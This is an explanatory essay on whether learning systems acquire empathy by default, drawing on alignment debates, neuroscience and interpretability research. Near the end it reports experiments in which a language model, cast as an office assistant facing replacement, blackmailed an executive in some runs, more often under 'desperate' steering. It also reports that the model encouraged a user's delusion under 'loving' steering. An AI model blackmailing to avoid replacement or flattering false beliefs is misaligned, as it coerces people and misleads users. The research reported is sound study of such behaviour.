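Cannell's argument starts from the fact that the world rarely hands out rewards. A program that plays a video game gets a score every few seconds, but a child who is learning to talk or climb gets almost nothing comparable. Cannell concludes that any learner that is going to become competent in a complex world needs a general motive to explore and gain control, and that hunger and pain are too intermittent to train a brain. He calls the motive for control *empowerment* and defines it by the mutual information between a learner's actions A and the later state of the world S′:

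I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits. A child who presses one of four buttons at random, each of which lights a different lamp, has 2 bits of influence over the lamps. Cutting the wires reduces this influence to zero. A learner that seeks empowerment will prefer a room where the buttons work to one where they don't.

Almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more knowledge and more control, so Cannell expects very different learners to converge on curiosity and empowerment. He explains the human desire for status as empowerment over other people. He attributes more specific goals, such as saving the world or doing God's work, to culture. He expects the first general AIs to learn from human culture rather than invent their own, so he thinks their values will fall mostly within the wide range of human values.

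Byrnes doubted that curiosity alone would lead a machine to human concerns. A curious machine could spend forever studying the colors of pebbles, or running a simple program that produces endlessly complicated patterns. He thinks infants have innate detectors for faces and speech that direct their curiosity toward people. Cannell answered that a motive for control does not have this problem, and that infants hear so much speech that they would learn it even without such detectors.

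They disagreed more sharply about social motives. Byrnes argued that a sense of fairness and a thirst for revenge suit life in small hunter-gatherer bands but don't help anyone invent a better solar cell. He noted that neurotypical people, autistic people and sociopaths differ greatly in the strength of their social drives, and that all three groups include very capable people. He also pointed out that developers can combine curiosity with any reward they like, such as growth in their bank balance. The resulting machine might pursue a goal that none of the roughly 100 billion humans in history ever had.

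Cannell conceded that anger at injustice has an innate circuit, that empathy needs at least some innate machinery, and that a learner could be powerful without either. He also agreed that a machine with only curiosity and empowerment would be unsafe. His argument therefore gives fairly good reason to expect similar ambitions in different learners, but little reason to expect similar kindness. He thinks somebody would have to add the empathy, and that it would be more fragile than the general motives and hard to scale up correctly.

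### Empathy by default

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy did not need a special mechanism to arise and that evolution mostly refined or restrained it afterward.

1. A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it learns to predict rewards from the state of its world model.
2. An efficient world model represents "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" in similar ways, because keeping two complete sets of concepts, one for oneself and one for others, would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.
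3. A reward predictor gives similar estimates for similar states.
4. So a learner that finds its own pain bad will also find other people's pain bad, even if its drives are entirely selfish.

None of these steps depends on neurons. Millidge expects the effect in any agent that learns to predict reward from a general world model, which could include future AIs. He also predicts that it will be stronger toward those who resemble the learner, which he thinks matches how people empathize more with their own group and with closely related species.

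Byrnes objected in the comments with a simplified example in which the brain rewards eating chocolate. Early in life, the sight of somebody else eating chocolate might lead the predictor to expect a reward, but no chocolate arrives and learning corrects the prediction. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) expands the point. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may feel well disposed toward feta on first seeing it. The feeling ends at the first bite, or as soon as somebody explains that it isn't tofu. Similarly, "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" have something in common, but only the first leads to a taste of tofu and a full stomach. Byrnes says the spillover "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime".

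A very small reward predictor makes the disagreement concrete. It uses two features, each with a weight:

predicted reward = w₁ · (somebody is in pain) + w₂ · (it is me)

The first feature is 1 when either the learner or the aunt is in pain. The second is 1 when the learner is in pain and 0 when the aunt is. The learner's pain brings a reward of −10, and the aunt's brings a reward of 0. After each event, the predictor changes the weight of every active feature by half the prediction error.

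| Experience so far | w₁ (shared) | w₂ (self) | Prediction for my pain | Prediction for the aunt's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| My own pain, once | −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Then the aunt's pain, once | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Then my own pain again | −3.75 | −6.25 | −10 | −3.75 |
| Ten such rounds in all | −0.28 | −9.72 | −10 | −0.28 |
| Unlimited rounds | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

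Millidge's effect appears in the second row, where the learner has never seen the aunt in pain but already expects her pain to be half as bad as its own. Byrnes's effect appears in the rows below, where each round removes a quarter of the remaining spillover until only the feature "it is me" predicts anything.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the correction happens, and how fast. The correction needs a feature that distinguishes the learner from other people. Byrnes is surely right that any competent world model has one, since an agent that confused its own meals with Ahmed's would starve. But the speed depends heavily on how strongly the learner represents the difference. If the "it is me" feature has a value of 0.1 instead of 1, a learner that can accurately predict its own pain will predict −9.9 for the aunt's. Corrective experience soon brings this to about −6.6, but halving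 that takes roughly 200 more rounds. The prediction still approaches zero eventually, though a learner might not live long enough to get near it.

The correction also stops when training does, so if engineers froze the predictor after the second row, it would permanently keep its −5 for the aunt's pain. An artificial network might therefore keep a kind of empathy that a brain would unlearn, but only if its training ended before the corrective experience.

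Millidge replied that people do lose empathy with age and repeated exposure, as he would expect from his theory. Byrnes accepts that some spillover lasts. For example, he still cringes when he sees somebody punched in the stomach. He suggests this is because he rarely sees it, and because the brain barely corrects false alarms of this kind when tensing one's stomach takes so little effort. Tensing at every flash at the edge of vision would be worthwhile even if only 2 percent of them came before a real blow. This explanation seems right for a cringe, but it would not explain why some people submit to torture for the sake of others, since that mistake, if it is one, does them extreme harm.

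### Simulation and dependence

Some readers gave other reasons for the idea that empathy arises by default. Jan Kulveit proposed that people predict each other by simulation, because other people are the most important part of our surroundings and very hard to predict, and each of us has a brain that is excellent at running a human mind. Simulating another person's situation would then set off some of the same feelings.

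A commenter under Millidge's post made a similar case in the language of reinforcement learning. A learner without enormous amounts of data will reuse its own world model, and perhaps its own actor and critic, to predict other agents, with small corrections. If the corrections are small enough, the learner may pick up the other agent's goals. But the commenter noted that it could pick them up in the wrong form. A learner that simulates Ahmed's love of chocolate might conclude that it would be good to eat chocolate too, which would make it Ahmed's rival.

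Soares suspected that empathy depends on human architecture, and he may have had this sort of quirk in mind. Simulating another mind on one's own machinery is efficient when the two minds are similar. A machine with no body and few of our drives would gain less from it, and another commenter worried that such a machine would develop separate circuits for modeling humans and for modeling itself. Humanlike drives would remove part of the difference between the machine and us. A pretrained model is a complicated case because it learns to predict people before it receives any reward of its own.

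Byrnes accepts that people simulate each other by default but denies that the simulation makes them care. For example, a reader said that when he turns around a losing game at the last minute, he imagines his opponent's dismay quite accurately, and it makes him chuckle. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues designed an artificial agent, EMOTE, that works out what another agent wants by reference to its own estimated values. For instance, it compares the other agent's attraction to red balls with its own attraction to green ones. But understanding that the other agent wants red balls gives EMOTE no reason to fetch one for it.

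According to the defence from dependence, the correction never needs to happen, because other people's welfare does predict one's own. A commenter described a very social species whose young cannot look after themselves. If dinner is late whenever the aunt is in pain, and a late dinner is worth −2, the small predictor's weights would settle at −2 for the shared feature and −8 for "it is me". The child would then continue to find her aunt's pain somewhat bad.

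Byrnes answered that this would last only as long as the dependence. He was not allowed to drive as a child, and he started driving without a second thought as soon as he was old enough. Once the child could cook, the −2 would fade as well. The commenter replied that being nice to people is rewarded in almost every environment, so adults keep predicting, correctly, that it is in their interest. That would explain much everyday politeness, but it makes the aunt's welfare, like her car, matter to the child only while it predicts reward. Neither defence produces what Byrnes describes as a person who won't stab you in the back when the situation changes.

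### What would preserve the spillover

Adults do have lasting empathy, so if Byrnes is right, something in the brain must prevent or offset the correction. There are three ways to do this in the small predictor.

- **Hide the difference.** If the predictor cannot use "it is me", it has to give the same estimate for both pains. With equal numbers of each, the estimate that minimizes the squared error is −5, so the learner also underestimates its own pain by half. Byrnes doubts that a brain could keep this information from its reward predictor. Engineers can try something milder by training a network to represent itself and others more alike.
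- **Withhold the error.** A circuit could detect that a thought concerns somebody else's feelings and block the correction. The weights would then stay at −5 and −5. Byrnes preferred this explanation in 2023, though he did not know how the detector would work.
- **Supply a reward.** A circuit could deliver a real reward of −5 when the aunt suffers. The prediction would then be correct, and further experience would confirm it. Millidge suggested something of this kind in his reply to Byrnes, with a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and sends a negative or positive reward accordingly. This would produce sympathy in one case and schadenfreude in the other.

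Withholding the error and supplying a reward would behave differently in a machine with another kind of learner. Withholding the error only protects an overlap that already exists, so w₁ would have nothing to preserve in a learner that represented itself and others separately from the start. Supplying a reward would work even there if the circuit could recognize another person's suffering, because the learner would acquire the concern from experience. But empathy would then be a drive that engineers had to build, much like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, rather than a consequence of the architecture.

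Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman built a simple mechanism of this general kind (*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, 2019). They added a component loosely based on empathy and the golden rule to a standard deep reinforcement learner, to reduce the harm it does to other agents while pursuing its own reward. They assume that the learner doesn't know other agents' rewards, but that some of its own, such as the penalty for physical harm, may also apply to them.

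Any such mechanism also has to deal with avoidance. A learner that suffers when it thinks about the aunt's pain can reduce its suffering by helping her or by thinking about something else. One reader said he would probably stop wanting a burger if somebody made him watch how the meat is produced, but he doesn't look because he likes burgers.

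## Brain research: how innate drives attach to learned concepts

Withholding the error and supplying a reward both preserve empathy in the small predictor, but both require an innate circuit that responds when the learner thinks about someone else's pain. It is not obvious how genes could build such a circuit, since each brain learns its own concept of, for example, an aunt, and may store it in a different place. Yet most children come to care about the people who raise them, so something must link innate drives to thoughts about other people. If that link depends on features specific to the brain, a machine with the same drives might never form it.

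### What genes cannot locate

Shard theory's claim that genes cannot easily build a circuit to detect a learned concept comes from Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Turner applies the claim to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, and whether somebody has higher status. He accepts that genes influence values but thinks they must do so indirectly.

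Experience shapes even basic perception. A commenter on Turner's post cited work from the 1960s in which Segall and colleagues tested five visual illusions in 16 societies. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal, but the illusion had no effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. The result suggests that a person's surroundings partly shape how the visual cortex works, though it does not show where in the brain a person's concepts end up.

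An innate circuit could still find a concept by its position if concepts formed in the same arrangement in everyone. Turner argues against this by pointing to people blind from birth, whose cortex develops a very different layout. In them, a circuit connected to where sighted people represent other people would miss its target. Blind people would then care less about others than sighted people do, but they don't. A reader objected that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout relates to what it computes.

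That is a fair objection to the argument about layout, but people born blind still show that the link between drives and thoughts can survive at least one large change in what the cortex learns. They have never seen a smile, and their cortex has learned from quite different material, yet they care about people as much as anyone does. However, blind children still have voices and touch to guide them, and the link might not survive a change in how the cortex learns.

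Another commenter suggested that genes could pick out a concept by examples. Ten compressed pictures of trees might be enough, since the neuron that responds most strongly to them probably represents trees. Genes could specify death as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner thought such schemes would usually fail if tried. Another reply was that adults often have to tell small children that death is bad and not a long sleep, which would be odd if children had an inborn aversion to it. People could dislike death simply because it would end everything else they want.

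Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced a detector for thoughts about other people at under 4 percent. After talking to another researcher, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8 percent. He later lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of 1950s criticism of the idea that chicks peck by instinct. These are one person's judgments, and little depends on them. Both sides accepted that genes can specify crude cues and that these cues influence what people learn to care about. Neither side had a detailed account of how a cue for faces could develop into concern for a friend who is out of sight.

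### From a crude cue to a thought

Byrnes offered an account of how innate drives attach to learned concepts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he posted in 2024 and has since revised as a preprint. A fear of spiders shows the basic mechanism.

1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to a crude pattern, such as a small skittering shape, and sets off a reaction such as a racing heart. It makes mistakes. A centipede can trigger it, and a motionless spider may not.
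2. The detector also pulls attention to the shape. If the child was daydreaming about a singer, the daydream stops, and her cortex is now occupied with the spider.
3. A *learned predictor* receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict the reaction. Byrnes places most of these predictors in the striatum and amygdala, which work closely with the cortex.
4. The predictor's output runs along a fixed path back to the innate circuit, where a strong prediction can set off the reaction by itself. The child's heart then races when somebody tells her there is a spider behind her, or when she just imagines one.

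The rule that trained the small predictor would also work for step 3:

Δwᵢ = η · (reaction − prediction) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of one neuron in the cortex, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and η is the speed of learning. Suppose that one neuron is active for every spider, that the reaction has a strength of 1, and that η is ½. Three spiders then raise the prediction from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The genes do not have to specify which neuron represents spiders. They only have to specify which reaction trains the predictor and where its output goes.

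A learned prediction can also override the innate detector. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines a small child who is frightened by a strange adult. The adult stays and plays without doing anything alarming, so the child's predictors learn to predict safety. On the adult's next visit, the innate circuit still detects an adult, but the prediction of safety overrides it and the child relaxes.

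### From a cry to sympathy

Sympathy requires more than this, because the reaction has to depend on what another person feels. Suppose the aunt burns her hand in the kitchen and cries out while the child is sitting comfortably.

The sound triggers an innate voice detector in the child's brainstem. Byrnes thinks detectors for voices, faces and a human way of walking all feed into one signal, which indicates that the child is thinking of another person. This signal turns her attention to her aunt and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Signals from the body normally constrain how the cortex represents feelings. Without that constraint, the representation settles into whatever fits the rest of the scene, which in this case is pain.

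A predictor that has learned to recognize the child's own displeasure now responds to this representation. The innate circuit therefore receives a signal for displeasure and a signal for another person at the same moment, and the combination indicates that somebody else is suffering. As in Millidge's suggestion, the effect on the child depends on whether she regards her aunt as a friend or an enemy, but it also depends on her level of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but one can write it roughly as a product:

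reward ≈ friendship × arousal × apparent pleasure

If friendship is +1, arousal is ½ and apparent pleasure is −4, the child receives a reward of −2. If the same cry came from a hated rival, with a friendship of −1, the child would receive a reward of +2, which is schadenfreude. Other learned predictors then extend the reward to thoughts, so the child comes to dislike the idea of her aunt in pain, even when her aunt is away, and to like the idea of fetching her a cold cloth.

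The design also prevents the correction that erased empathy in the small predictor. The predictor for displeasure learns only while the child attends to her own body. When it responds to her aunt's pain, η is zero, so it does not learn from the fact that the child's own hand is fine. In Byrnes's account, the brain therefore withholds the error and also supplies a reward. A separate predictor can learn what the other person means for oneself. In his example, it learns that conversations with Zoe, a tyrannical boss, are stressful for him, while the predictor for his own feelings responds to whether Zoe seems stressed.

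If this is right, the drive is tied more to the aunt's happiness than to the look of her smiles. The predictors draw on everything the child understands about the situation, so a secret favor could be rewarding because she expects it to please her aunt, while a smile she knows is fake might not be. But the circuit responds only to how the child thinks her aunt feels. A child who wrongly thought her aunt was happy would still get the reward, and so would a machine that misunderstood people in the same way.

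### How much of this biologists have observed

The evidence is strongest for the innate detectors. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often an approaching bird. As Byrnes explains in *Two subsystems*, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

Human newborns seem to have something similar for faces. In 1991, Morton and Johnson proposed a two-process account in which an innate mechanism directs a baby's gaze toward faces and a second system learns about faces from what the baby then looks at. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman showed in a 2012 computational model how such crude cues can build on each other, as the *Asterisk* essay describes. The model labels something as a hand if it sets other things moving. It then uses a face detector to work out where people are looking, on the assumption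 that people tend to look at hands. This work supports the steps from detector to attention to learning. But it concerns where a baby looks, and a baby could look at faces without caring how anyone feels.

In imprinting, the animal also comes to want the object it learns. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object it sees and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings raised apart from her have imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a dedicated predictor during those hours, that the predictor then permanently stops learning, and that the gosling finds it rewarding to be near whatever the predictor recognizes. He adds that he has not read enough of the research to know whether this is correct.

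A commenter under Turner's post noted that imprinting could work in two ways. The crude cue might attach to a particular concept, which the animal then uses in its decisions. Or the cue might just trigger reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner would develop whatever concepts helped it get more. The commenter expected both to happen. Watching a gosling follow a boot cannot show which mechanism is responsible. If reward is enough, almost any artificial reinforcement learner with the right cue could form the attachment, but if the attachment requires a dedicated predictor, engineers would have to build that too.

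Research on mice supports the claim that innate social drives have their own circuits in the hypothalamus. The *Asterisk* essay describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on circuits that make isolation unpleasant and make mice more sociable when they meet again. It also mentions that David Anderson's laboratory found a circuit that combines an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating. These results show where drives are located, but they do not show a learned concept triggering a drive.

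The evidence for learned predictors comes from animals less like us. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, and each kind sends signals to a different part of the fly's center for learned associations, so separate signals could train separate predictors. In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to whether the note the bird just sang came closer to an older tutor's song. This requires the bird to have stored the tutor's song, so a reward signal can depend on learned content. The same circuits suppress the error signals when the bird sings to a mate, much as Byrnes's account requires learning to stop at certain moments. However, learning a song is very different from developing concern for a friend.

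The steps specific to sympathy are conjecture. Byrnes cites no experiment that has found the signal for another person, the brief loss of attention to one's own body, or the cells that distinguish friends from enemies. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats free restrained rats, but only those they feel friendly toward. Byrnes admits that a simpler drive could explain both results, since a happy squeak from another rat might be an innate reward. He proposes finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go, and testing each destination as a possible site of the signal for another person.

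He is less confident about the later steps in the chain. He regards the innate detectors and the learned predictors as rock-solid, feels "pretty good" about the shifts of attention and the brief simulation of feelings, and calls his specific examples of social instincts "oversimplified at best". He believes in the simulation partly because he cannot think of another way to build most social instincts, which is weak evidence in a field where so much is unknown.

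### Does the body already make the connection?

Jan Kulveit thinks Turner's post confused many people about the problem. Evolution produced elaborate systems for regulating the body long before it produced a cortex, and even organisms without neural networks seek food and avoid danger. In his view, the cortex connects to these older systems through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict bodily signals, so each concept attaches to the old drives as it forms. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon produces bodily fear because the cortex has learned to associate such people with fear.

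Turner agreed that he should have said more about the older circuits. But he asked for evidence that the connection reaches abstract concepts, and he did not see how complex bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to explain.

The anatomy broadly fits Kulveit's view. Barrett and Miller (2026) describe limbic areas of the cortex that connect through a single synapse to the deep nuclei that regulate metabolism and the internal organs. In *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference*, Fermin, Friston and Yamawaki (2022) support their own model by noting that signals from the organs also travel up through deep structures to the insula, a region of the cortex. In a sample of 41 people, Kleckner (2017) found that those with stronger connectivity between the hubs of a proposed system for regulating the body did better on an indirect measure of sensing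 their own bodies. These findings establish a route between body and cortex, but it might carry only drives such as hunger and fear, and not values such as fairness.

Kulveit and Byrnes use different terms, but both think that innate bodily reactions train learned predictions. They disagree about whether the cortex's own predictions are enough to attach innate drives to learned concepts. Byrnes thinks they are not, because the cortex produces unlabeled variables, which an innate circuit cannot use until a dedicated predictor converts them into a signal with a fixed meaning. On Kulveit's view, it matters more to have something like a body, with internal states that the learner has to predict, such as hunger or a craving for salt.

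### The argument from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticized shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He argued that genes never need to search an adult brain. They build slightly different brains, and the versions that work better spread. He thought Turner's reasoning would also imply that genes could not code for a heart or a retina. Quintin Pope replied that evolution clearly succeeded, and that he and Turner were asking how, given the limits on what a hardwired circuit can do with a learned world model. A heart is also an easier case than a learned concept because it grows in the same place in nearly everyone, whatever they learn.

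Miller's other evidence is that human values are heritable. Heritability is a ratio of variances:

h² = V(genes) / V(total)

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences among people. For behavioral traits, it tends to rise as people grow up. Miller thought shard theory implied that it should fall, because he took the theory to say that genes set up the reward system before birth and upbringing takes over afterward.

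Byrnes was not surprised by the rise, because people with different innate rewards gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. A child whose drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing cannot adopt them if nobody at home mentions them and she is sheltered from them elsewhere, but she will probably have come across them by adulthood. Innate rewards also change with age, most obviously at puberty. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a trait, including values, but he did not think shard theory predicted any particular figure.

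Heritability also cannot show how much the learner matters, because it measures differences among people, and a feature that everyone shares adds nothing to those differences. If every human cortex learned in the same way, the cortex would contribute nothing to the heritability of kindness, even if kindness were impossible without it. Miller's evidence from the Human Connectome Project bears more directly on the learner. It indicates that genes influence structure and function throughout the brain, not only in the limbic areas. That is compatible with Byrnes's view, since innate large-scale wiring would bias each region of the cortex toward learning certain kinds of pattern.

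### What the mechanism requires

Byrnes's account relies on several features that brains have and another learner might lack.

| Feature | What it contributes | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors with their own sensory input | A response to faces and voices before the cortex has learned about people | Nothing starts training the predictors |
| Learned predictors with fixed outputs | Signals that innate circuits can use | The drive responds to cues but not to thoughts |
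| Continual learning at a variable speed | Value for new people and ideas, and protection of sympathy from correction | Values stay tied to old concepts, or sympathy fades |
| Involuntary attention | A match between the thought and the event that caused the reaction | Fear of a spider attaches to a daydream |
| Involuntary reactions | Reward or aversion even when it does not suit the learner's plans | The learner can switch off sympathy when it is inconvenient |
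| Internal bodily feelings | Examples of pain and pleasure to learn from | Another person's cry brings no comparable feeling to mind |

None of these obviously requires neurons, and engineers might be able to build substitutes into an artificial network. But even a learner with all of them could acquire different values from the same circuit. Byrnes argues that one circuit produces both compassion and the drive to feel liked or admired. The circuit responds especially strongly when somebody makes eye contact or says "hey", and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. If most of your rewards come at those moments, you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular.

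He imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably when somebody looks her in the eye. Her desire for admiration would end up strong relative to her compassion. He suggests the opposite for many autistic people, who may respond strongly to a distant voice but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He has not checked the related prediction that people with weak arousal responses care more about status relative to compassion. If he is right, an artificial assistant that encountered people only when they addressed it could have an exact copy of the human circuit and still come to care more about people's approval than their welfare.

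## Measurements inside networks: whether drives could attach to concepts there

Byrnes's circuit requires a learner that has a concept of other people's feelings, and a way to turn that concept into a signal with a fixed meaning. Biologists can only guess where a child's cortex represents another person's pain. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, compare one network with another, and alter an internal state to see what changes, so they can check whether the concepts exist. There is much less evidence on whether a drive would stay attached to those concepts as the network kept learning.

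### Do different networks group things alike?

When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. If brains converge on it too, a capable machine should contain much the same concept of suffering as a person.

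Researchers cannot compare the numbers directly, because the twelfth number in one network has nothing to do with the twelfth in another. One solution is to compare which inputs lie close together. Suppose the input is a photograph of the aunt smiling. In a vision network, the two nearest photographs might show the aunt laughing and a stranger smiling. In a language network that receives only the captions, the two nearest might be the aunt laughing and the aunt frowning. The networks share one neighbor out of two, so this photograph scores 0.5. The *mutual nearest-neighbor overlap* is the average over all m inputs, with k neighbors for each:

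overlap = (1 / mk) · Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)|

where Nₖᴬ(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in network A. Unrelated networks would score k/(m − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs.

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including distant ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA can rise without any real similarity between networks. Networks with longer lists of numbers score higher by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, this correction reduced the correlation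 between CKA and the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks come to match in which things are neighbors, but not in how far apart things are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the second half of that conclusion is premature. The correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over all layers, and in their tests at fixed layers the trend kept its direction. They also reexamined a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbor overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest to the smiling aunt may be other smiling people, but among a million they may all be nearly identical smiles, so the test is much finer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead reports large-scale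 agreement in the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbor test.

Some of the agreement may come from the networks' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random connections and only 0.612 after training. These figures may share the problems that Gröger and colleagues found, but they show that networks can score high without having learned anything. Agreement was also concentrated in the stages that process the input and did not extend to the later stages that turn it into a decision. Both results matter for a comparison with brains, because the cortex does not share the transformer's design and values show up in decisions.

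*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a more direct test. If larger and better-trained models approach a representation that brains share, they should also match recorded brain activity more closely. But Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of measure can change which models look most brainlike, and that a flexible enough statistical fit can give an unbrainlike model a high score. Most of this research concerns pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among networks that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored, although a planning agent would depend on such a network.

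### What a high score leaves open

If two systems agree completely about 980 of 1,000 situations and not at all about the other 20, their average agreement is 0.98. The 20 might include a sedated patient, a person trained to enjoy obeying, and a fly. Ordinary decisions seldom depend on such cases, but a powerful agent looking for the easiest way to reduce suffering might turn to them first.

People disagree about these edges too. Byrnes points out that some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't, and that someone may start caring about bees because their friends do. So there is no single human concept of suffering for a machine to match.

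*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity scores provide no criterion for what a representation is about. Two networks could group the same photographs together because the aunt is happy in all of them or because her mouth has the same shape, and the similarity score would be the same. The aunt's happiness and the shape of her mouth are two of the four things the child might come to value.

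A high score also doesn't show where the concept is located. Turning a map upside down leaves every town beside the same neighbors but changes where the towns are on the page. Similarly, engineers who located "suffering" in one network would have to locate it again in the next. The same problem arises for genes with each new cortex, though engineers can at least search each network after it has learned.

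### Emotion concepts in a language model

The most detailed search so far is by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, and recorded its internal activity on the stories. For fear, they then calculated

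v(fear) = average activity in fear stories − average activity over all the emotions

The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. A *probe* measures how far the current activity points in that direction, and *steering* means adding some of the direction to the activity while the model runs.

The probes respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" probe responded much more when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user was equally cheerful both times. The 171 directions differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was, and this difference correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The researchers did not find this surprising, since even a simple analysis of the words might show something similar.

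Steering changed what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In chess, a player rated 212 points above an opponent is expected to score about 77 percent. In another test, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. This rose to 72 percent when the researchers added "desperate", and fell to zero when they subtracted it or added "calm".

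*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that Anthropic claims only that these states function like emotions, not that the model feels them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the states may not even be the model's own. The model uses emotion concepts to predict what people will write, so steering would work even if a state represented the fear of a character in a story. This is a good objection to the idea that the model has emotions, but it is less of a problem for a sympathy drive, which needs a concept of what *other* people feel.

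The results also partly support Millidge's premise that a learner represents its own pain and other people's pain in similar ways. The model used nearly the same direction for the speaker's emotion whether the speaker was the user or the assistant, but an almost unrelated direction for the emotion of whoever was not speaking. A reward predictor trained on the assistant's distress during the assistant's turns might therefore respond to a user's distress while the model processes the user's message, but miss it while the model composes the reply.

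A drive could attach to a recognizable concept and still have bad effects. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally disagreed politely. When researchers added the "loving" direction, it encouraged the delusion and called the paintings a gift. Subtracting that direction made the model blunter. This may be because affection often comes with reassurance in human writing. If so, rewarding an AI for activity in this direction could make it flatter people.

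### Byrnes's three ingredients

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists what engineers would need in order to install social drives in a brain-like AGI:

1. concepts of human emotions, labeled so that code outside the learned model can read them;
2. attention to people, so that the AI uses these concepts when it notices people or thinks about them;
3. reactions to those thoughts, such as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

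Byrnes gives three ways an AI could get the labeled concepts. In biological imitation, the AI has humanlike emotions, learns to recognize them, and applies the same labels to other people, as the brain does in his account. In the interpretability option, the AI watches many videos of people and forms its own concepts of emotion, which programmers then find and label. In the third option, programmers build the concepts by hand. He suspects this is incoherent, because emotions are easy to list, but the hard part is how each one relates to faces, voices and situations, which an AI has to learn.

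Byrnes leans toward interpretability, and Sofroniew and colleagues have shown that something like it is feasible in a model that learned mostly from text. Interpretability also avoids a problem with imitating biology. Byrnes would like to leave spite out of the AI, but an AI that recognizes emotions by briefly simulating them might then be unable to recognize spite in others. He thinks engineers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. A full account of human emotions and moods would make all three options easier, but nobody has one.

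For attention and reactions, the only option he can think of is to imitate biology. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech, and engineers could make attending to people somewhat rewarding. Videos could supply experience for Sympathy Reward but not for Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is reacting to the AI. Approval Reward would need live conversations in which the AI solves a problem and somebody is pleased with the AI. Engineers could choose whose approval counts.

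A language model may already have part of the second ingredient. In eight test conversations, the "loving" direction became more active as the assistant's turn began, whatever the user had expressed. But a user had just addressed the model each time. During hours of programming, nothing might bring the people affected by the program back into the model's processing.

### A detector that stops learning and one that doesn't

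Byrnes calls one problem with the interpretability option the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction here is a learned predictor's output that affects what the AI wants. A comparable reaction in a child is a racing heart at the thought of a spider. The predictor needs a source of correct answers to train on, and engineers have to decide whether this training ever stops.

Suppose researchers train a detector to read an agent's internal activity and output 1 when the aunt is distressed and 0 when she isn't. The correct answers used in training come from a camera that watches her face. The detector works well for a year, but then she starts making video calls through a filter that always makes her look cheerful.

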